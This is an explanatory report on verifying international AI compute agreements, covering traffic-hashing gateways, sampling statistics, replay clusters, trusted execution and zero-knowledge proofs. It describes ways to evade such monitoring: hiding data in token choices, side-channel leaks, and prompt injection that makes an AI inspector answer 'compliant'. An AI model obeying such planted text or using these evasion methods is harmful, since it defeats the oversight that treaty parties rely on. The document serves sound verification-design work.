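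Even with a copy of the bits, the host could miss a signal that the processor hides in the timing of its messages or in properties of the light that the host's receiver does not measure. The host therefore places its own re-timing device on the line. The device converts the light into electrical bits and resends them at fixed times with its own laser. This removes anything the original light carried besides the bits.

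The host's re-timing device could change or drop hashes, so a second splitter placed after it sends a copy of the hashes back to the inspectorate's processor, which checks that they came through intact. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, allow each party to watch the other's messages without interfering with them.

This arrangement avoids the problem that designers of warhead barriers failed to solve, which was finding a processor both parties could trust. Each party trusts only its own processors, and both inspect the optical parts. In Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, these parts are also easy to swap, so either party can take one to a laboratory at short notice.

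The working paper leaves some practical problems open. If two processors' results differ, the party that detects the mismatch needs an alarm the other party cannot silence. The host also controls the building, so it could stop hashes from reaching the inspectorate. Cankaya suggests that the gateway could sign a running summary of all its earlier hashes, so that a missing hash would be detectable.

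### One challenge from start to finish

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If the model answers one customer in 120 tokens and a second customer in 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The next hash covers the remaining 40 tokens, and the host records this in an index.

Weeks later, the inspectorate names the first hash. Its message travels over a one-way link to the evaluation cluster, a small isolated group of computers inside the host's facility. The link is one-way because only the sending end has a laser and only the receiving end has a light detector. The host monitors the fiber for light going the wrong way.

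The host looks up the hash in its index and submits both questions, the contents of the 150 packets in their original order, and the technical details needed to repeat the work. The evaluation cluster hashes the packet contents and compares the result with the hash the inspectorate named.

Cankaya's working paper counts a challenge as failed if the records are missing or do not match the hashes. A softer rule would let a host with something to hide claim it had lost the data. But under the strict rule, an honest host that loses records to a disk failure also fails the challenge, and a mismatch does not show whether fraud or a random hardware error caused it.

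If the hashes match, the evaluation cluster replays the computation and checks whether it complies with the treaty. A different result on replay leads to an investigation, because the host may have described its work falsely or the equipment may have malfunctioned.

The gateway does not interpret the contents, so it cannot distinguish a chatbot's answer from a software update. The host may therefore publish labels, for example identifying one sequence of hashes as an answer and the next as a file download. The inspectorate can use the labels to choose what to challenge, and the evaluation cluster checks whether they are true.

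### What a match proves

If the gateway worked correctly, a match proves that the submitted contents are the ones it hashed. The gateway calculates the hashes directly from the traffic, so the host cannot commit to a false log, as it could if it calculated the hashes itself.

A match does not prove which model produced an answer. Under the example rule that only registered models may run, a host could run an unregistered model and keep perfect records of its answers, and every hash would match. Only the replay could expose this, by showing that the registered model does not give those answers to those questions. A match also does not show whether the answer broke another rule, whether the chips did other work that never crossed the link, or whether anything left the building by another route.

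### How many records to check

The inspectorate has no need to challenge every hash if it chooses at random. Let p be the fraction of hashes with false records, meaning that the host has lost or altered the records or has given an untrue account of the work behind them. One random check has a probability of 1 − p of missing the false ones. If the inspectorate makes n independent checks, the probability that all of them miss is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The probability P of finding at least one false record is therefore:

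P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one record in 1,000 is false and the inspectorate makes 3,000 checks, the probability that it finds no false records is (0.999)^3,000, or about 0.0497. The probability of detection, P, is therefore about 95 percent. When the fraction of false records, p, is small, 95 percent detection takes about 3/p checks.

| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false | If 0.01% are false |
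|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95.0% | 25.9% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data center, so 3,000 checks are as informative for 100,000 chips as for 1,000. But at a facility that produces 200 million tokens a second, 0.1 percent of the output is 200,000 tokens a second. The method is also unlikely to catch a host that falsifies records very rarely. If one record in a million is false, 3,000 checks have a 0.3 percent chance of finding a false one.

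The 95 percent figure is the chance of catching a host that cheats at the stated rate, not the probability that a host with a clean result is honest. Repeating the checks raises the chance of catching a cheating host. A host that cheats at a rate of 0.1 percent for two days, with 3,000 fresh checks on each day's records, has only about a 0.25 percent chance of escaping detection on both days.

The formula assumes that the host cannot predict the inspectorate's choices. In this design the host commits to the records before the inspectorate chooses, so it cannot clean up only the ones that will be examined. If the inspectorate used the host's labels to pick suspicious records, it might find more violations, but the formula would no longer apply.

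The formula also assumes that every check of a false record finds the fault. If a check finds it only half the time, p becomes p/2, and 3,000 checks detect a 0.1 percent rate with a probability of 78 percent instead of 95. If the host ran an unregistered model and stored its answers faithfully, comparing hashes would find nothing, however many the inspectorate checked. The probability of detection therefore also depends on how reliably the replay and the other tests in the evaluation cluster find faults.

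### A year of records for 100,000 chips

Cankaya and colleagues calculated how much data each party would have to store for a year. Their example is a data center with 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips that answers customers' questions at full capacity all year. They deliberately chose the most wasteful arrangement, in which each token has its own hash and travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting.

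| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 100,000 chips × 2,000 tokens | 200 million |
| Hashes per year | 200 million × 31.5 million seconds | 6.3 quadrillion |
| The inspectorate's hashes | 6.3 quadrillion × 32 bytes | 200 petabytes |
| The host's records | 6.3 quadrillion × 200 bytes | 1,260 petabytes |
| Disks for the host's records | 1,260 petabytes ÷ 28 terabytes | 45,000 |
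| Cost of those disks | 45,000 × €500 | €22.5 million |

A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes. The storage estimate leaves out the customers' questions, which take up much less space because each arrives as a single message. The estimated cost of the disks is less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. The disk price dates from early 2026, and the total leaves out servers, electricity and backup copies. The inspectorate's hashes would need about 7,100 more disks, which would cost about €3.6 million at the same price.

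Simple changes would make both archives much smaller. Storing one hash for every 150 packets, as in the example of the two customers, would shrink the inspectorate's archive from 200 petabytes to about 1.3. Hashing more packets together also makes it harder to guess the contents from a hash. The host could send several tokens in each message, compress its records, or store only the tokens and rebuild the formatting when a challenge arrives. A token's number fits into four bytes, so the tokens alone would take about 25 petabytes. The host would also have to keep any identifiers and times in the messages, because the rebuilt messages must match the originals exactly.

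The estimate is an upper bound for text answers from chips of that generation. Faster chips would produce more text, and data centers also exchange other data with the outside world, such as software, files and equipment diagnostics. Cankaya's research note on taps says its authors had no concrete data on the typical mix of traffic. If those other flows are large and the gateway hashes them all, the host will have to store them too.

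### How long the host must keep the records

A hash is useful only while the records behind it exist. Cankaya and colleagues set no retention period. The host would keep the records for as long as the agreement requires, or for as long as it wants to be able to show that it complied.

A long retention period favors the inspectorate. As Cankaya's working paper points out, inspectors could search old records with software that did not exist when the host made them, so a cheating host would have to anticipate future methods of detection. According to the research note, storing customer traffic, training data and some saved versions of models indefinitely is technically feasible, but its legality is likely to vary from case to case. Indefinite storage would also leave the host with a growing archive of its customers' questions, which spies could try to steal even if they could not get it from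 the inspectorate.

Besides the traffic, the host must keep what the evaluation cluster needs to replay an answer, including the exact weights that produced it, the software versions, the type of chip and the number of requests that the chips processed together. If one version of the model is missing, the cluster cannot replay any of that version's answers. Keeping these records takes little extra storage. A host that changed a one-terabyte model every day would accumulate 365 terabytes of weights in a year, about 0.03% of the 1,260 petabytes.

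Encryption keys can be harder to preserve. In some facilities traffic stays encrypted inside the building, so the gateway hashes the encrypted data and the host must keep the keys. Some chips have trusted execution environments, protected areas that hide data even from the machine's owner. If the keys exist only there and disappear when a session ends, the host can provide encrypted data that matches the hash, but nobody can read it.

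Some of the 45,000 disks would probably fail each year, and each unrecoverable record could mean a failed challenge. A second copy would reduce this risk but cost another €22.5 million. A treaty would also have to suspend deletion once the inspectorate has issued a challenge, or a host could delay until the retention period ran out.

When the period ends, customers or privacy laws may require the host to delete the records. Hashes cannot show that it has done so, because they can confirm that a copy exists but not that every copy is gone.

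Cankaya's working paper describes a way to prove that a particular machine has been wiped. Someone fills its entire memory with random data that the machine cannot compress, then asks for the values at randomly chosen positions and measures how quickly it responds. A machine that had kept some of its old data would not have room for all the random data, and fetching the missing part from another machine would take too long. By the same sampling formula, a machine that kept 1 percent of its memory for old data would have a 95 percent chance of failing at least one of 300 requests.

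Cankaya expects wiping a group of linked servers to take tens of minutes for their working memory and hours for their built-in solid-state drives. The experiments are at an early stage, and researchers don't yet know whether data could survive in spare areas of a drive that nobody can erase. The method would suit the evaluation cluster, where the host wants its records erased after each check. It cannot prove that a host has deleted a year's archive, because the host could already have copied the archive to another building.

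### What could escape the gateway

Much of the technology already exists. Deutsche Börse, which runs the German stock exchange, uses dozens of programmable taps to record trading traffic. In the research note, Cankaya estimates that materials for the taps in a data center with 200,000 chips would cost about $885,000, even if traffic were 100 times the expected volume. That is about 0.01 percent of the data center's cost, but it does not include the physical security needed to stop a host from running a cable around the taps.

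The software simulation of the complete gateway handled about 39 megabits per second, but the 100,000-chip data center in the storage estimate would send out about 320 gigabits per second, more than 8,000 times as much. Other groups have built devices that clean or re-time traffic at more than 100 gigabits per second, but their designs assume that everyone trusts whoever operates the device. Cankaya and colleagues call for specialists to attack a prototype. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a review that ranks this kind of testing among the least developed parts of AI verification. The company plans to spend 18 months on a testbed where one team builds verification equipment and another tries to defeat it.

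Even a perfect gateway would be useless if the host had another way to get data out. Experimenters have sent data from isolated computers by radio, sound and heat. One of the fastest methods listed in the research note turns a computer's memory into a weak radio transmitter that sends about 1,000 bits per second over three meters. At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a single chatbot answer would take only minutes. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes blocking such signals with enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections, and estimates that the materials would cost less than 1 percent as much as the monitored computers.

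The gateway also does little about hidden messages going in. Customers can write whatever they like, so a host could disguise instructions to its own machines as ordinary questions. The design therefore does not prevent hidden computation, but it makes the results hard to get out, though less so if the result is a short answer. Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough successful checks would also make hidden work unlikely, because the chips would have had no time for it. That is true only if the declared work nearly fills the machines, since idle capacity leaves room to cheat, as it does with the power meter.

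The scheme is particularly weak for training, because the chips exchange most of their data with one another inside the building. This traffic is far too large to store in full. Taps inside the facility could record random samples of it, but they would cost more than the gateway, and the copper cables within a server rack are difficult to tap.

The largest remaining leak is in the answers themselves. Small rounding differences between chips mean that a replay may not reproduce an answer exactly, so the evaluation cluster may have to accept some deviation. A dishonest host could exploit this tolerance by choosing among acceptable tokens to encode a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips working at full speed, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst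 case assumes that the host controls every answer. Comparing hashes cannot expose the leak, because each answer looks like legitimate text and its hash matches. Cankaya and colleagues propose two remedies. One is a replay exact enough to leave the host no choice of tokens. The other is for the gateway to add a little noise to the probabilities from which the model picks each token. They think this could, in principle, mask the rounding differences without making the answers worse.

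## Turning records into compliance verdicts inside the facility

When the submitted records match the challenged hash, the evaluation cluster must still determine which computation produced them and whether the treaty allowed it, then report the answer without releasing the records. Nobody has built such a cluster. The most detailed design is in a working paper by Cankaya, who invites specialists to find its mistakes. Some parts exist separately, including software that repeats AI computations exactly, chips with protected areas, and programs that generate cryptographic proofs of a model's answers.

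### One record's path to a verdict

Suppose the inspectorate is enforcing the example rule that only registered models may run, and it has challenged a hash covering a chatbot's answer. The challenge has arrived over the one-way link, and the host has submitted the records and the details needed for a replay.

The cluster contains at least three groups of computers from different supply chains. The host trusts the first group, the inspectorate the second, and a third party the third. Optical splitters send the same inputs to all three groups. Each group checks the packets against the challenged hash and then works through the record on its own:

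1. It removes the packet formatting, puts the text of the answer back together, and checks it against the host's label.
2. It runs the declared model on the customer's question and compares the output with the recorded answer.
3. It hashes the model's weights and looks for that hash in the treaty's register.
4. It checks the record against any other rules and produces a verdict.

The cluster compares the three verdicts and releases a message only if they agree. The message leaves through splitters and a re-timing device like those on the gateway. If the record complies, the message may contain only the challenged hash. If it does not, the message can list the hashes of the suspicious data, so both parties know which records to investigate.

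If the three groups disagree, the cluster releases no verdict and an investigation begins, as it does after a failed replay. Cankaya leaves the form of that investigation to the treaty's negotiators.

Because the parties' computers must agree on a verdict, each party has a veto. A host that expects a bad verdict could make its own computers return a different one. This would block the bad verdict but not produce a favorable one, and the host could not do it often, because under the design, faults beyond an agreed limit count as suspicious.

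### Three machines in place of one trusted chip

Like the gateway, the evaluation cluster needs no processor that both parties trust. If the host has rigged its group to answer "compliant" every time, the inspectorate's group will produce a different verdict whenever it finds a violation. If the inspectorate has rigged its group to hide a piece of the weights in a verdict, the host's group will produce an ordinary verdict, and the mismatch will keep the message inside the facility. An attacker has to make all three groups produce the same wrong output.

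Aircraft, railways and spacecraft already use redundant computers that compare results, though mainly to catch accidental faults. Researchers have also tried using the idea to defend against attacks. Cankaya cites N-Variant Systems, a project that ran different versions of a program and withheld the output until they agreed. Another project, SAFER PATH, addressed chips that might contain hidden switches. Its prototype used 30 identical processor cores on a single chip, so it demonstrated how to compare results but not how to combine processors of different designs.

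That diversity is essential, because a comparison cannot reveal an error that every machine makes. Suppose all three groups used the same software library to unpack network traffic, and a specially formed packet made the library skip the remaining checks. All three would report "compliant", so the false verdict would pass the comparison and leave the building. A flaw in a shared chip could have the same effect. Cankaya therefore wants separately sourced parts and as little common code as possible. This will be difficult for AI, since few companies make chips fast enough to run large models and most AI software depends on the same few libraries.

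Cankaya's partial solution is to divide each group into a simple device, the instructor, and a powerful commercial machine, the executor. The instructor sends the executor the model and the question, but not the answer the host recorded. The executor runs the model and returns its output, which the instructor compares with the recorded answer. A tampered executor cannot simply repeat the recorded answer, because it never receives that answer. The instructor can be small enough to check thoroughly. An earlier project, TrustGuard, described a comparable checking device in 3,543 lines of hardware code, which is short enough to prove mathematically that the device works correctly.

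However, the host supplies the inputs, so it could hide the expected answer in the wording of a question, where a tampered executor could find it. Running some replays on ordinary processors from several makers would make this harder, but those processors are slower.

### Why a replay can give different numbers

The three groups can agree only if different machines produce identical results. AI models often produce different results on different machines, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

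AI chips split long sums among many circuits and then add up the partial results. The order of addition depends on the chip's design, the software version, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. A different order can give a slightly different total. That small difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

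In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested whether these differences are random. The experiments used two common, unmodified programs for running models on rented Nvidia chips, usually with inputs of about 10,000 tokens. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when the chip model, software, number format and division of work among chips stayed the same. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model ran ten times on each of seven chip models, and the ten runs on any given chip model gave identical results. (Parameters are the numbers set in training, mainly the weights.) Results also matched between H100 and H200 chips, which belong to the same generation, but not between A100 and H100 chips.

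Changing the batch size usually changed the numbers, but changing the text of the other requests in the batch never did. The only real randomness came from certain models in compressed integer formats, whose software used routines that add partial results in whatever order they finish. For one of these models, switching to another routine removed the randomness.

The second part of the study was an emulator, a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of an Nvidia chip. To build it, Cankaya tested some of the chips' built-in functions on every possible 32-bit input and stored the results. The test model, Qwen3-4B, has 4 billion parameters and 36 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates the tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

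| Comparison with a real chip | Values that differed |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward part of one layer, on four chip models | none |
| Attention part, 4,000 tokens, 71 million values | none |
| All 36 layers on an A100, inputs of 32 and 250 tokens | none |
| One feed-forward step on an H100, 100 tokens, Nvidia's standard software library | 37.9 percent |

The failure in the last row came from an unpublished Nvidia routine that the emulator did not yet imitate. It did not appear in the tests with 250 tokens or more.

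These are strong results for a small model. Most leading models use a different design, mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token. The emulator does not cover these models yet, although all those tested except one in a compressed integer format also gave identical results in repeated runs on real chips. The study did not test training or other makers' chips. Training is more likely to use the routines that add numbers in the order they arrive, though some developers already avoid them.

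Exact emulation lets the evaluation cluster's three different machines reproduce the rounding of the host's original chip. It would also close the leak through the choice of tokens, and it can expose work hidden in a batch, because an unreported extra request often changes the numbers. When Cankaya replayed work on a different chip generation without emulation, the differences between the chips hid the effect of batch size. Some developers use software that gives the same result at any batch size, which makes replay easier but prevents the inspectorate from detecting an extra request from the numbers.

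Cankaya calculates that replaying 3,200 exchanges a day, each 6,000 tokens long, would take about three high-end server processors for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Imitating the rounding would take at least ten times as many. Since the evaluation cluster replays everything three times, it would need about 90 processors. Checking 32,000 exchanges a day, each 100,000 tokens long, would take thousands.

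Other researchers accept small differences instead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TAO that measures how much each type of operation normally varies between chips and accepts results within that range. The host can then use any approved chip at full speed, but a cheat can also operate within the permitted range. The paper also explains how to find the step where two computers' results first diverged. The computers compare results at the midpoint of the calculation, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. A calculation with a million steps takes about 20 comparisons. Investigators could use the same search to find where two groups in an evaluation cluster diverged.

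### Registered models and forbidden uses

The example rule is mechanical because the register check and an exact replay each pass or fail, so all properly working machines will reach the same verdict. Limits on the amount of computation, or a rule that certain chips may run models but not train them, are also largely mechanical.

A treaty might also forbid certain uses, such as fraud, covert influence campaigns or help with biological weapons. Cankaya considers the secret use of a registered model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. The replay will match the record even when the use is forbidden, so the verdict depends on what the text means. A question about how a toxin spreads could come from a hospital or a poisoner, and the record may not show which.

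Human inspectors who read the sampled records would learn the host's secrets, and there could be millions of records a day. The proposed alternative is an AI inspector, a model that reads the records inside the cluster and can return only one of a few fixed answers. In Agentic Witnessing, a protocol that Cankaya cites, an AI auditor reads private files and answers "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error". A prototype by Hausenloy and Li uses Anthropic's model Claude to examine chip measurements such as power use and temperature. It classifies the work as training or running a model, estimates the model's size, and returns a verdict with a confidence level and supporting evidence. That output is more informative than a fixed answer, but it also reveals more about the host's work.

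Cankaya's working paper gives no error rates for these AI inspectors and lists their resistance to deliberate deception as an open problem. Allen and colleagues treat the reliability of AI audits as an unanswered research question, particularly when someone has written the material to pass the audit. A host could attempt prompt injection by adding text to a record that instructs the inspector to answer "compliant". An inspectorate would need to know how often its inspector misses violations under such attacks, because the sampling calculations assume that checking a bad record reveals the fault.

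AI inspectors also make redundant comparison harder. If the three groups use different AI models, they will sometimes disagree about borderline records, and each disagreement blocks a verdict. If they use the same model, they will agree more often, but one well-crafted prompt injection could fool all three. A treaty could let the groups vote on matters of judgment while still requiring unanimity on mechanical rules, but two groups with the same flaw could then outvote the third.

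### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment could let a chip report which program it is running, without a replay. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Each time the protected area starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything that area keeps in memory, so the machine's owner can copy the memory but cannot read it. The chip also hashes the software as it loads and signs the hashes. Anyone can check this signed report, called an attestation, against the manufacturer's certificate and the hashes of the software they expect.

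Under the example rule, the host could run a program that loads weights only if their hash is on the register. The attestation would show that this program was running on a genuine chip, but not that the program was free of mistakes or what the host's other chips were doing. The inspectorate would also need to examine the program's source code and compile it independently to confirm that the compiled program has the attested hash.

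Trask and colleagues used this technology to test an AI model without its owner seeing the test questions or the testers seeing the weights. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used unpublished questions from a safety benchmark. The test ran on a Google cloud machine with one Nvidia H100. The design requires both parties to check the attestation, upload their secrets and approve each other's code before anything runs. Either party can hide parts of its code if those parts call only approved functions that cannot send data out.

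The pilot showed that two organizations would entrust real secrets to such a system, but it made compromises that a rival state might reject:

- Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the protected operating system exactly, because each build used private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and checked the attestation, although Google also owned the model under test.

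The pilot also released much more than a verdict, because AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers. The paper puts the loss of computing speed below 5 percent, a figure it takes from a 2023 Nvidia blog post. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles than speed.

The main weakness for a treaty is that the protection depends on trusting the chip maker. Trask and colleagues say it holds unless the cloud company and the manufacturer conspire, or the manufacturer's keys leak. In a treaty between rivals, the host may be the manufacturer's own government, which could demand the manufacturer's help. Cankaya doubts that states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone their own. Researchers have also repeatedly broken such protections, and a host has unlimited physical access to its machines.

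Large models also need many chips working together. Citing an earlier design study, Ansari (2026) reported in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Nvidia's protected mode did not cover work spread across several AI chips, and that Nvidia planned to add this coverage in its next generation of chips. Trask and colleagues name clusters of H100 and newer B200 chips as their next step, so their pilot does not show how well the method works at that scale.

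In September 2026, Ansari's *Beyond Training* rated attestation of running models as two to three years from use. The technology was commercially available, but none of the four AI services examined offered it for ordinary requests to their models. The study rated 20 ways to monitor or control running models and found none adequate against a highly capable state that operates the machines itself.

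### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspectorate would need neither a trusted chip nor its own computers in the host's facility. The host would send a proof that a registered model produced the recorded answer, and the inspectorate would check it on its own machines without seeing the model, the question or the answer. The proof would also have to show that the answer matches the gateway's hash. Otherwise the host could send a valid proof of a computation unrelated to its real traffic.

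*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work. The host first commits to the model's weights, then expresses the computation as equations between whole numbers and records every intermediate value. Most of the equations come from matrix multiplications, in which each result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets the inspectorate check a sum without adding it up. In each round, the inspectorate sends a random number and the host replies with a short formula that must fit its previous reply. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a false sum will almost certainly lead to a contradiction. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the host proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table. In practice, a hash can supply the random numbers, so the host can produce the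 proof without waiting for the inspectorate.

Generating the proofs is slow partly because AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while the proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The host must also account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one small training step for a 7-billion-parameter model took a total of 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory. The work fitted on one chip only because the program handled the layers one at a time.

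Proving speeds have nevertheless improved quickly. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover that handled 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, and compares it with FlashProve, a new system from Anthropic.

| System | Model | Chip | Proving time per token | Hides the weights |
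|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | one A100 | 0.39 seconds | yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters | one RTX PRO 6000 | 0.023 seconds | no |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token | one H100 | 0.009 seconds | yes |

The chips, models and security settings differ, so the table shows the trend but isn't a fair comparison. Sable is not a zero-knowledge system, because each proof reveals some values from the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, and its designers have proved the security of its protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

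A treaty would need proofs for only a sample of records. Cankaya calculated that 100 chips running zkLLM could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. If none failed, the inspectorate could be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.028 percent of the records were false. At FlashProve's reported speed, one H100 could produce about 9,400 proofs a day for a much larger model, but each proof covers a passage of only 1,024 tokens and by default checks only the one token that follows it.

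The numbers in the proof must also match those in the host's computation. These provers use a whole-number version of the model, whereas most hosts run models with rounded fractions. Sable's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3 percent of cases. A host would therefore have to serve its customers with the whole-number version, or the proof would describe a different computation than the gateway recorded. Cankaya's emulator could in principle run inside a proof and reproduce the original rounding, but nobody has worked out how to do this efficiently.

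Chatbots also usually pick tokens partly at random. Sable can prove that this choice was made correctly if the random numbers come from an agreed source. FlashProve's default check covers only the model's most likely token, and its optional check of a whole reply uses a looser standard.

Standard proofs of this kind hide the weights but require the model's architecture to be public, which a host may also want to keep secret. They are also poorly suited to rules that need judgment, because open-ended policies are hard to turn into equations, as Allen and colleagues note. A host could instead prove that an agreed AI inspector had processed the record and output "compliant". That would require another computationally demanding proof, and the inspector could still be wrong.

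Proofs of training are less developed. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of a limited form of training, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) requires less computation because it instead proves that a finished model performs as claimed on inputs the auditor chooses. Its reported times were added up from separate tests on artificial data, so they do not measure how long a complete proof would take.

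In September 2026, Ansari rated zero-knowledge proofs of running models as five to ten years from use because of the computation they require. Given newer provers, that estimate seems too pessimistic for spot checks of a host willing to run a model that uses whole-number arithmetic. It is easier to defend for proving every answer, since Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it.

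| Approach | What the parties must trust | Cost | Maturity | Data released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation cluster, mechanical rules | their own computers, and that the three groups share no flaw | at least 90 processors for 3,200 replays a day (calculated) | proposed; replay software works on a small model | a verdict and some hashes |
| Evaluation cluster with an AI inspector | the same, plus the inspector's judgment | additional model runs for each record | early prototypes | one of a few fixed answers |
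| Trusted execution environment | the chip maker and the protected software | under 5 percent of speed, according to Nvidia | on sale; pilot on one AI chip | signed software hashes and the program's output |
| Zero-knowledge proof | the mathematics and the checking software | about 40 to 50 times the original work in Sable, which does not hide secrets | working provers, with restrictions on the model | a proof and the model's architecture |

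### A cluster at every site or one shared facility

The host could generate zero-knowledge proofs on any of its own computers, but an evaluation cluster needs a guarded room. Cankaya leaves open whether each data center should have its own cluster or several should share one. With a cluster on site, the records never leave the building, even in encrypted form. The equipment might fill only three server racks. But if every data center had a cluster, the inspectorate's computers would handle the host's weights and customer data at every site, and each room would need protection against even very small leaks.

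A shared facility would be easier to guard and to equip with separately sourced computers. Ansari describes a related proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit for a neutral cluster that both the host and the inspectorate trust. But the host would have to send its records off-site, along with the model weights needed to replay them. If several hosts used the same facility, it would handle all their models and become the kind of target these designs are meant to avoid creating.

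The replay calculations suggest that data centers don't need to share a cluster to save computing power, since 90 processors would be a small addition to a site with 100,000 AI chips. For sites of that size, a cluster in each building seems the better choice. A host with many small data centers could use one cluster of its own for all of them. It would have to send records from one site to another, but they would not be in the same building as a rival's records.

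## Encrypting records under keys split between host and inspectorate

An evaluation cluster can check only the records that the host still has. If the host has deleted a record, the challenge fails and the inspectorate never learns what it contained. A sealed archive would hold a second, encrypted copy that opens only when several parties use their shares of the key. In the early 1970s, Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, began working on how to keep either side from misusing treaty data, which then came from earthquake sensors.

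### Sensors in Soviet boreholes

The United States wanted seismic stations on Soviet territory to check a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. Simmons explains in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* that the two governments had conflicting needs. The United States, as the inspectorate, had to be sure that the Soviet Union could not forge the readings. The Soviet Union had to be able to read every message, because an unreadable one might contain more than the treaty allowed. Ordinary encryption would have prevented forgery but hidden the messages from the Soviet Union.

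In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise. The sensor would send its readings unencrypted, followed by a short code calculated from the readings with a secret key. The host could read the data immediately, but had to wait for the key before it could confirm that the code concealed nothing. Using a new key for each block of data could shorten the wait to little more than the delay of a two-way satellite link.

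Public-key signatures, which appeared in the open literature a few years later, removed the wait. The sensor would sign each message with a private key and destroy the key if anyone tampered with the package. The host would check each message with the public key before letting it out. But the United States had created the private key and could sign anything with it. If the sensor detected a forbidden explosion, the Soviet Union could tell the United Nations that the Americans had invented the data, and the Americans could not prove otherwise.

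Simmons's team considered combining secret numbers from the host, the inspectorate and an arbiter into one private key that none of them would know. They dropped this idea because of practical difficulties with trusting the equipment. Instead, they linked three signing devices in a chain, one built by each party. Each device signs what it receives with its own private key, and all the parties have the public keys.

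Forging a message would require all three private keys. The host could not disown a reading by publishing its key, because the other two signatures would still count. If the host and the arbiter conspired, the inspectorate would still know which messages were real, though it could no longer convince outsiders of this. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* concludes that each party needs to trust only the part it contributed. The gateway of an AI data center could sign its hashes with a similar chain of signatures.

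### Messages hidden in signatures

A valid signature can carry a secret message. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) starts with a device that secretly has two private keys. Signatures from both keys pass the host's check, so the device can sign with one key to send a 0 and the other to send a 1.

Some signature methods leave room for much longer messages, because the signer has to choose a random number each time. The ElGamal method is an example. It uses arithmetic modulo a fixed number, in which only the remainder after division counts, so 20 modulo 17 is 3. In a toy version, the public numbers are 17 and 3, and the signer's private key is 5. To sign the message 10, the signer chooses a random number r, say 7. The signature has two parts. Part A is 3^7 modulo 17, which is 11. Part B is the number that makes this equation true:

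message = private key × A + r × B (modulo 16)

Here B is 5, because 5 × 11 + 7 × 5 = 90, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 16. The host sees only A and B and can confirm with the public key that the signature is valid. But anyone who knows the private key can use it to solve the equation for r. If the sensor used 7 to send a message, the inspectorate can read it without the host seeing anything unusual. With full-sized numbers, the hidden message can be as long as the visible one.

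*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces this discovery to a plan the United States was considering in 1978. The plan would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The plan's messages needed signatures that the United States could not forge, and those signatures could have carried hidden data. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of 1,000 silos, and a list of the occupied ones would have helped an attacker plan a first strike.

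Some of this history is uncertain, though the mathematics does not depend on it. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that a longer account by Simmons appeared about 20 years after the events and drew on notes he no longer understood. A reader of the blog also doubted the background story.

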